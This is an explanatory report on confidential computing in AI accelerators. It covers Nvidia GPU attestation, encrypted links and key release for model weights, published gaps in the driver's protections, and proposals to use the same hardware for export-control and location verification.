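# Trusted execution environments and hardware security modules in AI accelerators: assurance, performance cost and retrofitting limits

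## What the security hardware is and whom it is meant to stop

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as Google's TPU or one of Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs). Recent accelerators also include security hardware, which holds secret keys, checks the chip's firmware as it starts, and keeps data inside the chip hidden from the people who run the machine. Encryption has long protected data on disks and networks, but a processor has to decrypt data before working on them, and whoever controls the operating system can normally read them then. The security hardware is meant to prevent this, an approach the industry calls confidential computing.

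Three groups want to use this security hardware. AI developers want to keep thieves away from model weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. Customers want to send medical or commercial data to a model without revealing it to the cloud company. Governments want to check where exported chips are and whether anyone is using them for training that a rule or treaty forbids. All three would use much the same circuits, but they face different opponents, and hardware that stops a hacker may do little against a state that owns the chips.

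### Roots of trust, secure elements, HSMs and TEEs

Four terms recur in this field. They differ in what each device stores, what it runs and what its maker promises:

| Hardware | Stores | Runs | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | The chip's own secret key, or the seed for it | Fixed start-up code | The first check on the firmware is sound, so later checks can build on it |
| Secure element | Keys and credentials | Small, approved security programs | Someone holding the device cannot extract the keys |
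| Hardware security module (HSM) | Keys, often for a whole organisation | Signing and encryption; on some models, the customer's own code | Users can put a key to work without ever seeing it |
| Trusted execution environment (TEE) | Code and data in use | Ordinary programs, up to a whole virtual machine | The machine's operating system and operator cannot read or alter what is inside |

A root of trust has no lower layer to check it, so NIST, in its glossary entry *roots of trust*, defines it as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, advise designers to keep it as small as possible. They also note that if its code is permanent, an attacker cannot change it, but the manufacturer cannot patch it either.

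Secure elements developed from the chips in smart cards. The trade association GlobalPlatform describes them, in *Introduction to Secure Elements* (2018), as tamper-resistant platforms, typically a single-chip microcontroller. They come as separate parts or as blocks inside a larger chip. Their makers have them tested against attack, and GlobalPlatform requires the highest grade of vulnerability analysis in the Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying security products. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, which certifies such products itself, found in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that none of the AMD, Arm and Intel platforms for TEEs in server processors had gone through a Common Criteria evaluation.

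An HSM in the usual sense is a separate physical device. IBM's 4758, from the late 1990s, had its own processor and memory inside an enclosure that erased the keys if someone drilled into it or exposed it to extreme temperatures. Bartock and colleagues also count the trusted platform module (TPM), a small chip on the motherboard of most business computers, as a special type of HSM. In proposals for AI accelerators, the term is used more loosely and usually means an on-chip security processor, a small core on the accelerator's own silicon with its own key and firmware. Such a core can do much of an HSM's work, but calling it an HSM does not mean it has the enclosure, tamper sensors or certificate.

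The TEE is the only one of the four that can run an AI workload. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, defines it in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) by three properties: outsiders cannot view data in use, change the data, or change the code. The consortium promises only "a level of assurance" of each. A TPM protects keys and records but cannot run arbitrary programs. The common form of TEE on servers is now the confidential virtual machine, which the processor encrypts and isolates from the host's software. Intel's version is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

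### How attestation works

A distant customer cannot see whether a machine really has a TEE or has switched it on. Attestation fills that gap. It is a signed statement by the hardware about its identity and the firmware or software it has loaded. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's 2023 reference model, separate the device that produces the evidence from the verifier that judges it and from the party that acts on the verdict, for instance a server holding the decryption key for a model. The details vary by product, but the sequence is nearly always this one:

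1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key. On Nvidia's H100 the factory burns the key into fuses, according to Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100*, and Nvidia issues a certificate for the matching public key. The certificate is the manufacturer's word that this key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. Every time the chip starts, it performs a measured boot. The fixed start-up code computes a hash of the next piece of firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if a single bit of the firmware changes, and only then hands over control. That firmware measures the next piece, and so on upwards.
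3. The verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce.
4. The chip signs its measurements and the nonce together, and returns the signed report.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the chip's certificate, and follows the chain of certificates up to the manufacturer's root certificate, which it already holds.
6. It compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes of firmware and software that it has decided to accept. The manufacturer usually publishes the values for its own firmware.
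7. It checks that the manufacturer has not revoked the key or the firmware version, as a manufacturer should do after a leak or a serious bug.

The measurements also need protection, because malicious firmware could otherwise erase the record of itself. A TPM protects them with registers that software can extend but not overwrite. Each new measurement m changes the register's value from R to Hash(R ‖ m), where ‖ joins two strings end to end. The final value therefore depends on every measurement and on their order. A malicious stage can add measurements once it starts running, but it cannot remove its own hash, which the previous stage has already recorded.

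The nonce prevents anyone from replaying an old clean report, but a compromised machine can still forward the challenge to an uncompromised one and pass back the answer. ANSSI makes the related point that proof of a genuine TEE shows only that one exists somewhere, not that the customer's code is running in it. The usual remedy is to put a session key in the signed report and encrypt all further traffic with that key, so that only the TEE that produced the report can read the traffic. The customer sends the decryption key for the data or the weights only after the checks have passed.

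A valid attestation report proves only that a particular key signed particular measurements after the verifier chose the nonce. Any other conclusion is an inference that can be wrong. If someone has copied the key out of the chip, the signature proves nothing about the hardware. Birkholz and colleagues note that a device may collect the values long before it signs them, so a report signed today may describe the device's state when it booted weeks ago. ANSSI also points out that the host can add memory pages to a confidential virtual machine after launch, and that the launch measurement does not include them.

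A matching hash shows that the code is what the verifier expected, including any bugs, but not that it is safe. The security engineer who writes Unmitigated Risk says the TPM could show what had booted but not "whether what booted was good". Few organisations ever maintained a list of correct values to compare against. Revocation also lags, and the same writer's chronology records that in 2022 Intel processors with publicly known flaws were still passing attestation months after disclosure.

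A boot-time report also doesn't show what the machine computed afterward. Nvidia describes its GPU attestation as proof that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic Nvidia firmware. A GPU that passes could be training a language model or forecasting the weather. To learn which, a verifier needs measured software higher in the stack that records the workload, and must trust that software.

### Encrypted links and the training step

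A TEE protects what is inside its boundary, but AI workloads constantly send data across it, between the main processor and the GPU and between GPUs. Confidential systems generally encrypt this traffic with AES-GCM, a form of authenticated encryption, which hides a message and exposes any change to it. AES is a standard cipher that scrambles a 16-byte block under a secret key. In GCM mode, the sender uses AES to encrypt a nonce and a running counter, producing a stream of random-looking blocks, and combines each with a block of the message: Cᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ AES(K, nonce ‖ i), where P is the plain text, C the encrypted text, K the key and ⊕ a bit-by-bit exclusive-or. The sender then computes a tag, normally 16 bytes long, by treating the encrypted blocks as the coefficients of a polynomial, evaluating it at a secret point derived from the key, and masking the result with one more AES output. The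 receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if it differs. An eavesdropper can still see the size and timing of messages. The sender must never use the same nonce twice with the same key, because a repeat reveals how the two messages differ and can let an attacker forge tags.

Training produces a great deal of such traffic. In the simplest arrangement, every GPU holds a full copy of the model. At each step, each GPU runs a different share of the training examples through its copy, measures the error, and computes a gradient, which gives for every weight how the error would change if that weight changed. The GPUs then add their gradients together in an exchange called all-reduce, which leaves each of them with the same sum. Each GPU makes the same update, so the copies stay identical. In its plainest version, the update is w ← w − η(g₁ + … + g_N)/N, where w is the weights, gᵢ is the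 gradient from GPU i, N is the number of GPUs and η sets the size of the update. A common method passes pieces of the gradient around a ring of GPUs, and each GPU sends 2(N−1)/N times the size of the full gradient. For a model with 8 billion weights and two bytes per gradient value, each of eight GPUs sends 28 gigabytes per step. Inside a server, this traffic usually travels over NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between GPUs. Between servers, it passes through network cards, which sit on PCIe, the standard link between a server's main processor and its devices. The largest models do not fit on one GPU, so engineers also split the model itself, and the GPUs exchange intermediate results in the middle of a step.

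### Three adversaries

Security engineers state what a feature should withstand in a threat model, a list of attackers and attacks. For accelerators three attackers matter most.

The mildest threat is an intruder who breaks in over the network, or another tenant who rents part of the same machine. ANSSI considers ordinary virtual machines adequate protection against other tenants. It still recommends confidential virtual machines as a second layer because they make flaws in the host harder to exploit.

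The cloud operator is harder to stop. A rogue administrator controls the host's operating system and the hypervisor (the program that runs the virtual machines), and so can normally read or rewrite any customer's memory. Confidential computing is mainly meant to prevent this, and ANSSI knows of no other hardware-based protection against it on the market. The agency says the technology makes attacks harder but is "not secure enough" against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks.

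The last adversary is the chip's owner, who has physical access and plenty of time. An owner can attach probes to the wiring, interfere with the power supply, open the package, and ruin a few chips while learning how. Published threat models differ in how much of this they cover. The Confidential Computing Consortium includes "basic" physical attacks, such as eavesdropping on the wiring between components and reading memory modules after removal, but excludes long or invasive work such as scraping a chip open. ANSSI reports that the hardware vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks. A buyer who relied on the consortium's paper could therefore expect protection that the vendor does not offer, so the vendor's own terms are the better guide here. The consortium also aims only to make attacks uneconomic for the attacker, and concedes that nation states may judge this differently.

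All three depend on the manufacturer, which installs the keys and signs the firmware. Buyers have to trust it, and a government able to coerce it could undermine every guarantee at once.

Customer privacy mostly involves the first two adversaries, because a customer who doubts the provider can follow ANSSI's advice and move to a trusted one or buy their own machines. Protecting model weights involves a wider range of adversaries. A developer that trains in its own buildings worries about intruders and its own staff, and one that rents its computers must also guard against the operator. A developer that installs its model on a client's premises, or in a data centre under a foreign government, has handed the weights to the third adversary. Birkholz and colleagues list this case among the standard uses of attestation, describing a manufacturer that ships a machine-learning model inside a device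 and wants to hide it from attackers who may include the customer.

In treaty or export verification, the third adversary is present from the start, because the party under inspection owns the chips. ANSSI's advice does not help an inspector, who cannot choose a more trustworthy owner. The attacker's aim also changes, from stealing a secret to getting a false report accepted. The owner can always switch the chip off or cut its connection. TEEs do not guard against that, so an inspector needs a rule for how to treat a chip that stops reporting.

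### From the TPM to the H100

The security hardware on sale today grew out of products designed to stop other kinds of attacker. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, standardised the TPM in 2003 to protect a computer's owner from malicious code that loads before the operating system. Intel's SGX followed in 2015. It let a program set aside an enclave, a region of memory that the processor encrypts and closes to all other software, and it could attest to what the enclave had loaded. According to Unmitigated Risk, its main early use was copy protection for films and similar content on desktop computers. In that use the attacker was the computer's owner, who stood to gain only a single key or video stream. Cloud companies then adopted SGX for shared servers, where programs from unrelated customers run on the same processor. Researchers have steadily published attacks on SGX since 2017.

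SGX protected only the main processor, so any work a program sent to a GPU was unprotected. Volos, Vaswani and Bruno (2018), in *Graviton*, proposed the first well-known remedy. Normally the GPU's driver, which runs on the host, decides which program gets which part of the GPU's memory, and an attacker who controls the host can abuse that power. Graviton gave the final decision to the GPU's command processor, the unit that receives instructions from the host, and left the computing cores and the memory controller unchanged. Its threat model included an attacker who controls all the host's software and taps the memory wiring and the PCIe link, but who cannot get inside the chip packages. A GPU's main memory sits within its package, so Graviton did not encrypt it. Volos and colleagues had no such hardware to test, so they emulated the new functions on existing Nvidia GPUs. Machine-learning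 programs lost 17 to 33 per cent of their performance, mostly because of encrypting commands and data on their way in and out.

Nvidia brought the idea to market with the H100, the first chip of its Hopper generation, which added an on-chip root of trust and measured boot. In July 2023 Nvidia opened an early version of confidential computing mode (CC mode), the setting in which the GPU works as a TEE. It later made the mode generally available for virtual machines with a single GPU. An H100 cannot provide this protection alone. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the GPU extends a TEE on the server's main processor, which must support AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. A customer who relies on the GPU therefore also relies on AMD or Intel.

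## How confidential computing works on an Nvidia GPU

To run a model on a rented H100 server without letting the cloud operator copy the weights, an AI developer first needs the GPU to start in CC mode and prove that it has done so. The developer then releases the key to the weights, and the server moves them from its main processor to the GPU over wiring that the operator could tap. Nvidia's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), outlines these steps. Much of the detail comes from outsiders. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the system by logging what Nvidia's open-source driver code exchanged with an H100 and comparing the results with Nvidia's patents. The test server had an AMD processor with SEV-SNP and gave one GPU to each confidential virtual machine.

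### Power-on and secure boot

The operator first switches CC mode on, and the setting takes effect when the GPU next resets. Four kinds of engine inside the GPU then do the security work:

- The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks the firmware that follows.
- The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU and negotiates keys with the driver.
- The Secure Processor (SEC2) checks signed commands, wipes memory and probably signs the attestation report.
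- The copy engines move data in and out of the GPU, encrypting or decrypting them on the way.

It is not certain which processor handles attestation, because Nvidia's own materials conflict. In a 2023 talk, Nvidia said it was the FSP, but in its patents it is SEC2. Gu and colleagues could not look inside the chip to find out, but they see no difference for security because both processors are within the trusted boundary.

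The GPU combines measured boot with secure boot, which refuses any firmware that lacks Nvidia's signature. On some boards a separate microcontroller checks the FSP's firmware before the FSP's permanent start-up code checks it again. The GSP's firmware comes from outside the GPU, bundled with the driver, and loads in three steps:

1. The driver copies the firmware into ordinary, unprotected memory and sends the FSP its address, hashes and signature.
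2. The FSP copies the first piece into the GPU, verifies the signature and lets the code run.
3. That code copies in the much larger resource manager, verifies it and starts the GSP.

An operator can alter the firmware while it sits in ordinary memory, but the altered copy will fail the signature check. This arrangement also lets Nvidia change the GSP's firmware through a driver update.

CC mode also blocks the address windows on the PCIe link through which an administrator can normally read and write the GPU's control registers and memory. Gu and colleagues tested the register window by reading all 16 megabytes of it, four bytes at a time. The share of reads that returned a non-zero value fell from 7.94 per cent with CC mode off to 0.02 per cent, or 1,042 fields, with it on. Nvidia has not published what most of its registers do, so outsiders cannot tell whether those 1,042 fields are harmless.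 The researchers asked the company to explain them.

According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the GPU also disables its hardware debugging port and performance counters, because an attacker could use the counters to infer what a program is doing. It lets the server's remote-management controller read only anonymous data about the card's health.

### The virtual machine and its session keys

The driver has full control of the GPU, so a driver under the operator's control would defeat the scheme. The driver therefore runs inside the confidential virtual machine, next to the customer's application, and the host assigns the whole physical GPU to that virtual machine. The application needs no changes. But the virtual machine holds all the code and data before they go to the GPU, so an attacker who breaks into it gains everything the GPU was meant to protect.

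The driver and the GSP next agree on keys through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry protocol for authenticating a device and opening an encrypted session with it. They use a Diffie–Hellman exchange, and in the textbook version the driver picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ mod p, where g and the large prime p are public. The GPU picks a secret number b and sends gᵇ mod p. Both sides can then compute gᵃᵇ mod p, but someone who sees only the two messages has no practical way to do so.

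Both sides derive all their working keys from this shared secret. Gu and colleagues list 44 on an H100: six for traffic with the GSP, six for SEC2, and 32 for the eight logical copy engines. Each copy engine uses different keys for each direction of traffic, and different keys for ordinary programs than for the operating system's kernel, so one stolen key doesn't expose the rest of the traffic.

### The GPU's report and its check

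The GPU signs its attestation report with an attestation key that it derives from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, so different firmware produces a different key. The identity key from the factory signs a certificate for the attestation key rather than the report itself.

The report contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It also lists the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware. The verifier uses these versions to fetch the matching reference integrity manifests, which are signed lists of the correct hashes. It also checks with Nvidia's online service whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain. The verifier uses its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate instead of the one the driver supplies, since a compromised driver could supply a false one.

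Nvidia's attestation service or a local verifier can carry out the check. The output is a token, a signed list of results that other software can read. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* has the full list, of which these are the main entries:

| Claim | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Nonce match | The report answers this verifier's challenge |
| Hardware model and entity ID | The type of GPU, and an identifier for it |
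| Certificate status | The chip's certificates are valid, expired or revoked |
| Report signature | The signature on the report is genuine |
| Driver and VBIOS versions | The releases that the GPU is running |
| Secure boot | On or off |
| Debug status | Debugging facilities enabled or disabled |
| Measurement result | The hashes match Nvidia's manifests, or do not |
| Overall result | Pass or fail |

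An optional field identifies the GPU's connections to NVSwitch chips, which route NVLink traffic within a server. None of the claims covers the GPU's location or the program it is running. The manifests give verifiers the reference values that TPM users mostly lacked, but only for Nvidia's own firmware and driver, so the developer still has to decide which virtual-machine software to accept.

A GPU report alone is also not enough, because it does not cover the virtual machine that controls the GPU. Intel (2026) therefore recommends checking both together. Its attestation service verifies the evidence from the TDX processor, forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia and returns one token with both results, for up to eight GPUs at a time. (The section "Can the chip's owner defeat attestation?" discusses how firmly the two reports are tied to each other.) If Nvidia's service does not respond, Intel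 issues no token. Customers can avoid that call by installing a local verifier, but it still needs Nvidia's manifests and revocation data.

In Intel's sample token for a Blackwell server, the certificate chain for the GPU's report expires on 31 December 9999, while the certificates for the manifests expire in 2027. If real chips carry the same date, a compromised GPU key will stay valid unless its certificate is revoked.

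In CC mode, the driver blocks all work until someone sets a "GPU-ready" bit. The attestation software normally sets it after a successful check, but users can also set it by hand, according to Nvidia's release notes (Nvidia, 2025). The bit can therefore stop a careless user from skipping attestation, but a remote party can't rely on it and needs the signed report.

### Releasing the key to the weights

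The reports matter most when something valuable depends on them. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes releasing secrets such as model decryption keys only after its service has verified the GPU's report together with the processor's measurements. The component that makes this decision is usually called a key broker. Products differ, but a broker could work like this:

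1. The developer encrypts the weights under a key K and uploads only the encrypted file. K stays with the broker, ideally inside an HSM.
2. The virtual machine starts and creates a temporary key pair. It requests a processor report that includes a hash of the public key, and a GPU report. Both include a nonce from the broker.
3. The broker checks both reports against the developer's policy. The policy might require an approved virtual-machine image, secure boot on, debugging off and a driver version without known flaws.
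4. If every test passes, the HSM encrypts K under the virtual machine's public key and the broker sends it. Only that virtual machine can decrypt it.

The broker needs both reports because the weights can leak from either the virtual machine or the GPU. If it checked only the processor's report, a genuine confidential virtual machine could pass the weights to a GPU with CC mode off, whose memory the host can read. If it checked only the GPU's report, an ordinary virtual machine could receive K, and the operator could copy the weights from that machine's memory before they reached the GPU.

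The HSM protects the key K only until its release. If a server later fails attestation, the broker can refuse its next request but cannot take back a key it has already sent. Nvidia describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, although its release notes recommend repeating it regularly.

### Through the bounce buffer to the GPU

The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its own memory, which the processor encrypts with a different key. The GPU cannot read that memory directly, so the driver encrypts a block of weights with a session key and puts it in a bounce buffer, ordinary memory that both the GPU and the host can read. A copy engine fetches the block, checks its authentication tag, decrypts it and writes it into the compute protected region, the part of GPU memory that the host cannot access.

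Each side keeps its own count of messages and uses it to form the nonce, so if the operator replays an old block, it will fail the tag check. Nonces can run out. Nvidia warned in August 2025 that this would crash applications using several Hopper GPUs, and that the only way to get new keys in that mode was to restart the virtual machine. Single Blackwell GPUs couldn't change keys during a session at that time either.

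Commands, like data, need protection, because an operator who could alter them might make the GPU copy its memory somewhere readable. For memory management, the driver begins with a small set of signed commands, which SEC2 verifies. These set up 16 launch channels inside protected memory. From then on, the driver encrypts each batch of commands and puts it in the bounce buffer. A launch channel then brings the batch into protected memory, decrypts it and runs it.

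The weights are unencrypted inside the protected region. Once a computing core has accessed this region, the hardware blocks that core from accessing any unprotected memory, so a faulty or malicious program cannot write the weights directly to memory the host can read. Results leave through a copy engine, which encrypts them. When the program frees memory, SEC2 overwrites it. A reset deletes the session keys and clears the GPU's memory before the host can read it again.

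### What the host can still see

Gu and colleagues examined six routes between the virtual machine and the GPU. They found that most of the bulk data and commands were well protected, but the bookkeeping around them was not.

The worst case was the channel on which the driver sends management commands to the GSP. The driver encrypts the contents of each command, but the queue's headers and position markers stay readable in shared memory. The queue's address table begins with its own address, so a malicious host can easily find the queue by scanning memory page by page for an entry that matches its own location. The host can then watch commands come and go, and guess some of their types from their length. It can also change the position markers, which might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands.

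The researchers also found smaller leaks. They timed 4,394 transfers between the processor and the GSP and found that 4,096-byte transfers took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so an observer could estimate a transfer's size from its duration. SEC2 neither encrypted nor signed the signals it sent when it finished wiping memory. A host could tamper with these signals, but it could not forge the wiping commands, which were signed.

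These findings show that the protection is incomplete even against an operator who uses only software, the attacker that CC mode was built to stop, though none of them amounts to stealing the weights. Gu and colleagues attribute the gaps to older parts of Nvidia's driver, which the company has to adapt one by one. They reported all the gaps to Nvidia. The study used driver versions 550 and 570, and later releases may have closed some of them.

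The sixth route, for CUDA, carries the customer's data, model weights and programs. CUDA is Nvidia's software for running general programs on its GPUs, and the relevant parts are closed-source. The researchers could see which keys CUDA requested and when it called encryption functions, but could only speculate about how it used them. They couldn't inspect the firmware inside the GPU, or the hand-over between the GSP and SEC2 during boot. Multi-GPU operation was unavailable on their machine. Nvidia's assurances are the main evidence for these parts of the system.

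### Is the GPU's memory encrypted?

Data-centre GPUs keep their working data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that share a package with the processor. Published descriptions conflict on whether CC mode encrypts this memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur never mention HBM by name, but they refer once to keys for encrypting and decrypting "the virtual machine and GPU memories", which suggests that it does. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells confidential AI services, states that HBM and the GPU's cores hold unencrypted data. Gu and colleagues also say that code and data must be unencrypted in the GPU's memory while the GPU works on them.

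The second reading is very probably right for the H100, H200, B200 and B300. Nvidia states in its August 2025 release notes that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with memory chips outside the processor's package, encrypts traffic to those chips. The entry for the B200 has no such statement. This would make sense if Nvidia encrypts memory traffic only where it leaves the package and relies on the package itself to protect HBM. The firewall around the protected region guards the data against an operator with software access, as encryption would, but an owner with physical access is hindered only by the difficulty of opening the package and probing the connections inside.

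### Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin

The three generations differ mainly in the links between GPUs, which matter little for a small model but are essential for a large one.

| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main processor's memory | Encrypted by AMD or Intel processor | Encrypted by AMD or Intel processor | Nvidia's Vera processor supports confidential computing |
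| Processor–GPU link | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Encrypted, through bounce buffers; direct link encryption planned | Encrypted |
| NVLink between GPUs | Not encrypted in multi-GPU mode | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| HBM | Very probably plain | Very probably plain | "Protected", with no detail on encryption |
| GPUs in one protected domain | One, or all eight in a server | One, two, four or eight | 72 |

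Hopper's multi-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, assigns all eight GPUs in a server and the four NVSwitch chips that connect them to one confidential virtual machine. Nvidia left NVLink traffic unencrypted in this mode for speed, and instead extended attestation to the switches. Other tenants can't read the traffic because none of them shares the links, but someone who taps the wiring between the GPUs can. During training, that traffic includes gradients and often parts of the model.

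Blackwell has encryption circuits on NVLink, but the software to use them arrived late. The August 2025 white paper describes up to eight Blackwell GPUs with encrypted NVLink, while the release notes from the same month list support for only one GPU per virtual machine. A user later confirmed in the Nvidia developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* that eight B200s were running with full NVLink encryption under driver version 590. Super Protocol (2026), which sells confidential AI services, reports that customers can now also choose two or four GPUs, which lets a cloud company divide an eight-GPU server among several customers using confidential computing.

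Blackwell's link to the main processor is also due to change. Under two standards, TDISP and IDE, the virtual machine authenticates the GPU and then lets it read private memory directly, while hardware at each end of the PCIe link encrypts the traffic. This eliminates the bounce buffer and the extra copying, which removes one source of delay (see "Where the slowdown comes from"), but it requires the virtual machine to trust the GPU with its private memory. The processor, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them must all support the standards. Gu and colleagues report that driver 590 still used bounce buffers for both Hopper and Blackwell, and that Linux first supported PCIe link encryption only in version 6.19, in February 2026.

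Vera Rubin extends the protected domain from a server to a rack. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single security domain of 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera processors and the connections between them. StorageReview reports that the rack encrypts every bus, including NVLink. Nvidia also lists confidential computing as supported on Vera, the rack's main processor, but not on its predecessor, Grace. Nvidia's 72-GPU Blackwell racks use Grace, so they lack the protected processor that confidential computing depends on. Buyers therefore cannot rely on a seller's "confidential computing" label alone for a Blackwell product. Supermicro's *Secure AI*, for example, markets an eight-GPU server and a 72-GPU rack with 36 Grace processors together under that label. The public evidence on Vera Rubin so far consists mostly of Nvidia's own descriptions and press reports based on them.

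A large training run needs more than one server or rack, so data has to travel between servers through network cards. Servers normally use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory without involving the main processor. In August 2025, Nvidia listed this as incompatible with CC mode on Hopper and Blackwell, so traffic between servers had to pass through the virtual machine, which had to encrypt it separately. Nvidia says Vera Rubin's network cards have encryption engines for traffic between GPUs.

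### What Nvidia leaves out

Nertney and Mandakolathur set out the threat model for CC mode, which covers software attacks, cryptographic attacks, replayed data, attempts to load old and vulnerable firmware, and "basic physical attacks". It excludes sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service. The operator can always cut the power, which destroys the session keys but exposes nothing.

Nvidia uses "basic physical attacks" to mean devices inserted into the PCIe or main-memory wiring to read the data passing through. Its promise to protect against these attacks goes further than ANSSI's summary of the vendors' terms would suggest, but it partly depends on other companies. AMD's or Intel's processor encrypts the main memory, so Nvidia cannot guarantee more protection there than they provide. Gu and colleagues give opening the package to probe its internal connections or HBM as an example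 of an excluded attack, which they consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip. That is reassuring for a customer worried about a cloud technician, but less so for an inspector checking a government's own chips.

### Designs for other accelerators

Most alternatives to Nvidia's design come from research, and several try to avoid new GPU hardware. Gu and colleagues describe two of these, SAGE and Honeycomb. SAGE uses an SGX enclave on the main processor to check the GPU and establish a root of trust in software alone, while Honeycomb analyses GPU programs for safety before loading them. HIX instead changes the connection between the main processor and the GPU, but does not protect against hardware attacks on PCIe or the GPU's memory. Researchers have also built confidential computing into other accelerators, including IPUs and NPUs, which are processors designed for machine learning.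 Designers of those chips can generally change the hardware more freely than researchers working with a finished Nvidia GPU.

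## The case for relying on the security already in the chips

Some policy researchers and US lawmakers want to enforce export controls against the chips' owners with hardware that Nvidia built to protect customers from cloud operators. They argue that the necessary parts are already on sale, that modest assurance now is better than strong assurance in several years, and that a check can be worth having even if some people can beat it.

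*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), makes the best-known version of the argument. It describes much of the required functionality as "already widely deployed on various chips, including cutting-edge AI chips". Apple uses such hardware to keep unauthorised apps off iPhones, and Google uses it to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. CNAS proposed starting with a firmware update that ties an exported chip to an operating licence. Later chips would show signs of tampering, which would suit places inspectors can visit occasionally. Eventually, chips would resist tampering well enough to make visits less necessary. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to build adequate hardware security.

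Companies already sell and test some of these functions. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* gives customers the commands to collect signed evidence from an Nvidia GPU, using a fresh nonce, and to check that evidence. *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, an announcement by the certification consultancy Corsec, reports that the H100 has passed validation under FIPS, the US government's standards for cryptographic products. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports location checks, argues that Nvidia could extend attestation to cover a chip's location "through a software update, introducing no new hardware vulnerabilities".

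This is good evidence that attestation works in ordinary use, but much weaker evidence that it can withstand an owner who tries to defeat it. CNAS warns that manufacturers do not typically design these products to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. It wants the products hardened before anyone relies on them for export enforcement, and recommends the early firmware version only as an extra precaution for exports that governments have already decided to allow.

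### Why an imperfect check may be worth having

Supporters compare these checks with present enforcement, which relies heavily on paperwork. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, keeps a list of restricted buyers. According to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a smuggler can set up a new shell company in days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to add it to the list. In one reported case, a smuggler ordered 2,400 AI chips through a Malaysian shell company, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China.

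Inspectors can also be looking at the wrong machines. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe the 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Supermicro. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for machines that had already gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald suggest confirming the serial numbers that inspectors read with a signed report from the running GPU, which is much harder to fake than a sticker.

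Proponents consider a check useful if it becomes "more costly for malicious actors to evade export controls". A smuggler who stands to gain G from diverting chips will go ahead only if G > C + pL, where C is the cost of getting round the controls, p is the chance of getting caught and L is the loss that would follow. Even a check that skilled people can beat raises C for them, and it raises p for anyone who makes a mistake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares such checks to email spam filters, which people keep using although some spam gets through, because "something is better than nothing".

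C also depends on how well an attack scales. A firmware flaw may cost a great deal to find, but the finder can then use it on thousands of chips for almost nothing. An attack that needs delicate work on each chip costs roughly the same for every chip. Supporters of early deployment therefore worry most about software flaws and copied keys, and less about a laboratory that can open one GPU.

The case is much stronger against smuggling businesses than against a state under treaty inspection. CNAS and IAPS sort attackers by how much they will spend and how much they fear discovery. IAPS expects an imperfect location check to deter companies that spend little and strongly fear getting caught, and probably also those that spend heavily but want to stay hidden. Attackers who do not mind discovery would face little more than higher costs and occasional setbacks. A government that wants chips for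 its own AI programme may value them very highly and have no reason to fear a foreign court, so G is large and L is small.

Supporters also say the chip industry would benefit. BIS cannot tell where chips go after export, and CNAS says this forces the agency to apply its controls to whole classes of products and buyers. The CAIS Action Fund argues that location checks would let American companies export more.

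### Timing a signed reply

Satellite positioning is a poor way to find a GPU. The signals often cannot get through a data centre's walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains, and researchers have built equipment to fake them for about $200. A delay-based check uses the speed of light instead:

1. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a timer.
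2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature against the chip's certificate.
4. The landmark converts the time into a maximum distance. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so D = 200 × T/2, where T is the round-trip time in milliseconds and D is the distance in kilometres.

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight, routers add delays and the chip needs time to sign. Each millisecond of such delay adds 100 km to the maximum distance.

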